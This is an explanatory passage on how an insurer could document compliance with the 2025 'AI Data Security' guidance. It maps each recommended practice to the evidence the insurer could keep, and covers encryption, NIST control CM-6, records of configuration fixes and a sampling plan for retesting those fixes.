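The most relevant official guidance on AI data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends ten practices but gives no criteria for meeting them, so the insurer has to decide what evidence would show that it follows them.

| Recommended practice | Evidence the insurer could keep |
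|---|---|
| Classify data and control access | The inventory, and dated replies to requests that should fail |
| Encrypt data at rest, in transit and during processing | Encryption settings, tests of each connection, and attestations for confidential computing |
| Use storage that meets the FIPS 140-3 standard for encryption modules | The cloud company's certificate for the module it uses |
| Track where data came from and how it changed | A signed record of every letter added to the vector database, which nobody can edit later |
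| Assess risks continually | Results of repeated tests, including failures |

Under the guidance, an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. The insurer's log of answers therefore needs the same protection as the letters, even if no answer mentions a diagnosis.

NSA recommends AES-256 encryption but doesn't ask for customer-managed keys. The provider's default encryption could therefore meet the recommendation for stored data while failing a posture tool's high-severity rule. None of the ten practices covers revoking stolen credentials, so a company could follow all ten and still leave stolen credentials working.

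NSA refers readers to NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of controls, for general security, but does not choose a set for AI systems. The closest match for fixing misconfigurations is CM-6, on configuration settings, which requires an organisation to document its settings, put them into effect, approve and record any exceptions, and monitor changes. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that would adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI, such as running agents.

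For each repair, the insurer should keep the old and new settings, the time of the change, the name of the person who made it, and the response to a request that should now fail. The record for the notebook might show that an outside connection succeeded at 14:02, that the engineer removed the public address at 14:05, and that the same connection failed at 14:06. A screenshot of the new setting would be weaker evidence, because the setting might not have taken effect. The insurer should keep these records for as long as it keeps its access logs, or longer if the EU AI Act or another law requires it.

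Someone other than the engineer should then repeat a sample of the tests. Suppose the insurer has marked 50 findings as fixed, but five of the faults have returned. A reviewer who retests ten findings chosen at random has a 69% chance of catching at least one of the five. Testing 20 raises the chance to 93%.
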